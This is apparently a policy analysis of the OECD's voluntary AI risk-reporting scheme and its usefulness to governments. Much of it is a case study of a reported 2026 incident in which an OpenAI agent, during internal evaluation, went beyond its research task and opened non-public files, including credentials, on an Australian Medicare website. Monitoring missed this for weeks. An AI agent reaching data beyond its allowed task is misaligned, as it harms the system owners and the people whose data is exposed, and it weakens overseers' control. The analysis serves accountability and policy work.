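| OpenAI | That management can decide on a release without its safety advisory group | 2.A and 21.A |
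| OpenAI | Which authorities it would notify of an AI incident | 3A and 3B |

Question 2.A would be a particularly good test of OpenAI's report. In 2025, the report still described an old method of scoring safeguards on the day the company published a new one. If the 2026 answer matches the safety framework in force when it was submitted, OpenAI is at least keeping the report up to date.

Cohere did not report in 2025, so its first report can only be a baseline for its later ones. Readers could still compare it with the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, since all three companies develop models and should receive the same questions.

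The OECD said that reports submitted by 1 September 2026 would feed into its next review, which does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. The second-quarter reports should qualify, but the list gives only a quarter for each report, so it is unclear whether the third-quarter reports from OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere arrived in time. Because the reports contain so many tick boxes, the OECD could replace the "many" and "some" of its first study with exact figures, though these would still only reflect what organisations claimed about themselves.

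## What a government without a frontier developer can use

An official in a country without a frontier developer can use the reports mainly to judge how a company manages risk. The reports contain little about what the newest models can do, and they appear too late to warn anyone of an incident. Officials can, for example, compare what OpenAI had told the OECD about incidents with what it did when one of its agents opened non-public files on an Australian government website in June 2026.

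### What the newest models can do

Suppose the official works for a cybersecurity agency and wants to know whether a model released this week can find flaws in hospital software. The OECD does not ask for test results in either version of the form, so the reports are unlikely to contain the answer. At best, the official will find a link to the right system card. OpenAI included 12 such links in April 2025, but by June 2026 the list lacked every model released in the previous 14 months.

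Governments also want to know how well a model suits their own country. In Washington in January 2026, Vinay Mohan Kwatra, India's ambassador to the United States, said that if he asked how much Indian data ten of the world's models contained, the answers would vary widely, and that the share would be much higher in Indian models, according to the transcript of Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The OECD asks about the sources of training data, but OpenAI replied in 2025 that its system cards describe them "at a high level", to protect trade secrets. That isn't enough detail to work out India's share.

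Reports from domestic companies are unlikely to fill the gap. A local firm that builds a health chatbot on a foreign model may know little about that model. Bogen and colleagues found that specialised application providers often have limited knowledge of their suppliers, and so struggle to answer questions about data quality or risk. The official and the local firm therefore depend on the same foreign developer for information.

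The greatest difficulty is with models that nobody outside the developer can use. The agent in the Australian case ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A system card normally accompanies a release, so a model like this would not have one, and the OECD's current form does not mention unreleased models. An official could have read every public document about OpenAI's products without learning anything about the system that reached a government server.

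### How a developer manages risk

The reports are more useful to an official choosing a supplier or writing tender questions, because management structures change slowly and the common format makes companies easier to compare.

The best questions to ask a supplier depend partly on its size. Many smaller developers described their testing in detail but wrote little about governance, which Bogen and colleagues suggest may reflect limited resources and less mature procedures. An official could ask a small firm who takes charge when a test goes badly. A large developer can probably describe its committees readily, so asking when one of them last delayed a product, and why, would reveal more.

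A report also preserves a company's claims, so readers can compare them with later events. In April 2025, OpenAI told the OECD in answer 2a that it evaluated advanced agents in real time, through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". Fourteen months later, one of its agents opened the Australian files, and OpenAI discovered this only in August, when it reviewed old runs.

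The two facts do not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI did not specify which agents it monitored, so the answer may have covered only those in its products. It may also have changed its systems since writing the answer, or the monitoring may have been in place and missed the behaviour. The explanations have very different implications for a government considering using OpenAI's agents, and its officials can cite the old answer when they ask OpenAI which one is correct.

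In answer 2c, OpenAI wrote that it tested some pre-release models in secure environments with restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. The answer covered only "certain types of testing", and OpenAI did not say whether the models could use the internet, so a reader could not tell whether a model in such an environment could reach a foreign government's website. Version 2.0 is better because developers can tick a box for restrictions on internet access, but an official would still need to ask whether the restrictions apply during training.

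In both cases, the official would have had to learn of the incident elsewhere to see what the answers left out. The reports are therefore more useful for questioning a developer than for deciding in advance whether to trust it.

### The Medicare portal incident

The agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked its model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it also opened non-public files on the site. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were among them.

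The table uses Australian dates. The access took place early on 19 June 2026 in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, where OpenAI is based. Most of the dates come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the date of the public announcement comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

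| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security problem | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
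| 24 September | Australia makes the incident public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the access during a review of "billions" of past agent runs, which it began after a July incident that affected Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It notified Services Australia about four weeks after discovering the access, through an address meant for security tips from the public.

#### The question and OpenAI's answer

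OpenAI's latest report to the OECD at the time of research was from April 2025. In question 4f, the OECD asked whether and how the company shared information about incidents "as appropriate, with relevant other stakeholders", and whether it reported incidents publicly. OpenAI answered yes, "when appropriate", including through disclosures to regulators "where required" and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. In its answer to 4e, it also listed "coordinated disclosure practices for vulnerabilities", which normally means telling a system's owner about a flaw before telling the public.

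An Australian official who read these answers in June could not have learned from them how soon OpenAI would report an incident, or whether it would notify a foreign government at all. OpenAI's email to Services Australia fits the description of coordinated disclosure reasonably well, and the four-week delay did not break any promise in the report. The OECD can remove a company whose conduct doesn't match its report, but this answer was too vague for the delay to be clear grounds for removal.

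The words "where required" also gave Australia little protection. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police said, more narrowly, that they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Romanian news article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that the Australian government now wants to stop letting companies decide whether to report such incidents, which suggests that no law already required OpenAI to notify Australia.

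The OECD did not design the reporting framework for alerts. It accepts reports at any time but invites companies to update them only once a year, and it publishes them to everyone at the same time. A company could not sensibly use such a form to warn one government about an unrepaired security problem, because attackers could read the warning too. OpenAI's second report covers the third quarter of 2026, when the company found and disclosed the access, but even the new form has no question about individual incidents. The OECD's separate AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news reports, so it generally picks up an incident only after the press does.

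#### What could have shortened the delay

A more specific answer would still have helped. If OpenAI had told the OECD that it notifies the national cybersecurity agency of any affected country within three days, Australia could have held it to that, and the notice could have arrived in mid-August. But 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident. To shorten that period, OpenAI would have needed to detect its agent's behaviour sooner, which a promise about notification would not have achieved.

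High-level contact did not help either. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government, according to Head Topics. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident then. Many smaller countries would struggle to get such a meeting.

The Australian government was slow too. Its staff took about 36 hours to find the email and about nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the access, Cyprus Mail reported. Any government could reduce part of this risk by giving AI developers one staffed contact point. The OECD could publish these contacts next to the reports, which would leave companies with less excuse for failing to find the right one.

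The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But in the statement relayed by IT-Online later that month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The statement also covered activity on sites run by three other Australian bodies, although OpenAI says some of that material was public. A government therefore needs a fast first notice and follow-up reports, and a yearly questionnaire is a poor way to deliver either.

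#### Australia's response

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

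In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review's findings are unpublished, so other governments can copy the recommendations but cannot see all the reasoning behind them. Australia also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly would probably receive some protection from those penalties, which should encourage them to report. The length of the reporting period is still undecided.

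OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they support a duty to report incidents involving agents. Such a duty would give Australia a deadline that a regulator can enforce, which voluntary reports lack. A small country could pass a similar law but might find it harder to enforce against a company with no staff or offices there.

### System cards and the laws of California and the EU

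The official can also turn to documents that companies publish for other reasons. The table compares the main ones.

| Source | Most useful for | Main limit for a foreign official |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results for a particular model | Each company chooses its own format, and internal models usually have no card |
| Documents for California's frontier AI law | How a developer handles catastrophic risks | They cover few companies and few everyday risks |
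| Material prepared for the EU's AI Act and code of practice | Evidence that a developer complies with EU rules | Much of it may never become public |
| OECD reports | Comparing risk practices across many kinds of company | They are voluntary, and nobody checks whether they are true |

An official concerned with severe risks should probably read a frontier developer's legal documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, before reading its OECD report. Companies have a legal reason to keep those documents accurate, while the worst penalty the OECD can impose is removal from a list.

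The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code is not legally binding, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) points out that the OECD scheme differs from the EU's rules in being both voluntary and public. A developer may therefore give EU regulators evidence that officials in other countries, such as Kenya, never see.

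The overlap between the OECD framework and the EU rules could help that official. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared Version 2.0 with the AI Act and the code of practice. It found that 80% of the OECD's questions cover subjects that are also in the EU rules. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the rules, which is a little under half of all the questions on the form. Ségerie and Salter see this mainly as a saving for companies, which can reuse their evidence. But a company that reuses evidence could also publish information it had prepared only for the EU. The comparison does not show that companies will publish such details.

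Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Office should make sure regulators elsewhere can learn from how the code was designed. That would help a government write its own rules, but would not give it access to what developers submit to the EU.

The OECD scheme still has three advantages over these sources. It puts every organisation's answers in one format on one website. Its 2026 list covers nine countries, including India, Romania and South Korea. It also includes companies that do not train frontier models and so fall outside laws on frontier AI, such as the Indian IT services company Infosys and the Paris transport operator RATP. A city that wants to use AI in its metro could learn more from RATP than from OpenAI. These advantages help a government much more with ordinary AI purchases than with understanding the most dangerous capabilities.

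### Evidence that governments use the reports

Governments have promoted the scheme more visibly than they have used it. On 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Japan's communications ministry, the OECD, Infosys and Microsoft hosted a session on how shared reporting practices could support national policies. The OECD's summary of the session describes what voluntary frameworks can do, such as help governments learn faster, but mentions no government decision based on a report. Some of the new questions in Version 2.0 of the scheme are based on the summit's commitments.

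Kwatra said before the summit that India wanted to move from commitments to outcomes and towards measurable global progress. He also spoke at length about building Indian models, including one trained on 22 Indian languages. A government that trains its own models can learn about them directly instead of relying on a foreign company's report. Few members of the HAIP Friends Group could afford to do this on India's scale, and India would still need information about the frontier models its citizens use.

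The G7 and the Friends Group have mostly given the scheme political support and workshops. The OECD presented Version 2.0 at the Tech7, a technology meeting linked to the G7. Alliancy's article on the presentation, *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, calls the first year's total of 25 reports modest.

Companies make stronger claims about government use. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a business article on the OECD's website, describes the reports as comparable disclosures that governments can "aggregate, compare, and build upon", but names no government that has done so. It compares the reports to large banks' standard risk disclosures, though banks must make many of those disclosures by law, and supervisors can check them. Bogen and colleagues more cautiously expect the reports to help researchers, and "eventually" policymakers,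 identify good practice.

An incident's influence on legislation is easier to trace than a report's. Australia is considering six duties for AI companies, including prompt notice of incidents, independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays a story from the Guardian. These duties resemble parts of the G7 code, but that does not show that officials consulted any company's report. The government ordered its review because an agent had entered its website.

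Procurement is probably the easiest place to start, because officials can use the reports there without a new policy. In a tender, they could ask each bidder for its latest report, a list of any changes since, and the evidence behind two or three answers. The contract could then make those answers binding, which the OECD cannot do.

The OECD has also begun to analyse the new submissions in a series of posts, starting with *Inside AI risk management*, followed by *Governing agentic AI*, on how organisations manage agents. An official with little time could use such summaries to see which controls are common, then ask a supplier about any missing from its report.

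### Proposals and objections

#### Disclosure of audits

Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations disclose which answers an outside auditor has examined. Officials could then rely more heavily on those answers. A company that has had no audit could simply say so. The usual objections, that audits are expensive and that extra demands would drive away volunteers, especially small firms, therefore apply more to compulsory audits than to disclosure.

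A better objection is that readers might misunderstand what an audit covered. An auditor can confirm that a safety committee meets every month without judging whether its decisions are sound. If the OECD adopts the proposal, it should ask for a plain description of each audit's scope next to the answer the audit supports.

#### Metrics

The same researchers suggest adding quantitative measures, which would make companies easier to compare and help employees show their managers that safety work produces results. But companies measure risk in different ways, and some figures would reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI found the Australian access by searching its old runs, whereas a developer that never searched could report zero incidents and look safer.

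The OECD could avoid some of this problem by asking how long companies take to notify the people affected after discovering an incident. In the Medicare case, this would have been at least 29 days. A company would not look worse on this measure just because it had searched harder for incidents. Companies could still delay the official date of discovery, so the OECD would need to define when an incident counts as discovered.

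#### Credit in procurement

Bogen and colleagues propose counting a report in a bidder's favour. This would give companies a commercial reason to take part, but also a reason to write the report as advertising. The researchers warn that people may come to see the reports as a compliance or public relations exercise, and a buyer that gave points to anyone with a report would make this worse. Giving points for specific answers would work better, but procurement staff would have to read them.

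The credit could also be unfair to domestic companies in the Friends Group countries whose organisations cannot report. If Thailand rewarded bidders that had reported, Thai companies could not earn points that were available to American ones. To avoid this, Thailand would have to accept an equivalent document from local firms until the rules changed.

#### Wider eligibility

Opening the scheme to every country in the Friends Group would remove this unfairness and give officials more information about their own industries. *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency* proposes also including chip manufacturers and companies that provide computing power, and doing more research on agents and model security. Including those companies could help a government learn about more of the supply chain behind a product.

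The main objection to a larger scheme is that it could be harder to use without being more informative about frontier models. The scheme already grew in 2026, apparently without gaining a frontier developer. Bogen and colleagues suggest letting readers filter reports by an organisation's size and role, which would at least let them exclude a school's report when searching for model developers.

Eligibility also depends on a link to the OECD's standards, and without this condition the OECD would have less basis for expecting participants to share the same principles. Excluded governments may not need to wait for the OECD to drop the condition, because the rules admit organisations from any country that adheres to its Recommendation on AI. Kenya or Thailand could make its companies eligible by adhering. This would help its officials learn about local suppliers, but they would still have to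 take questions about frontier models to the companies that build them.
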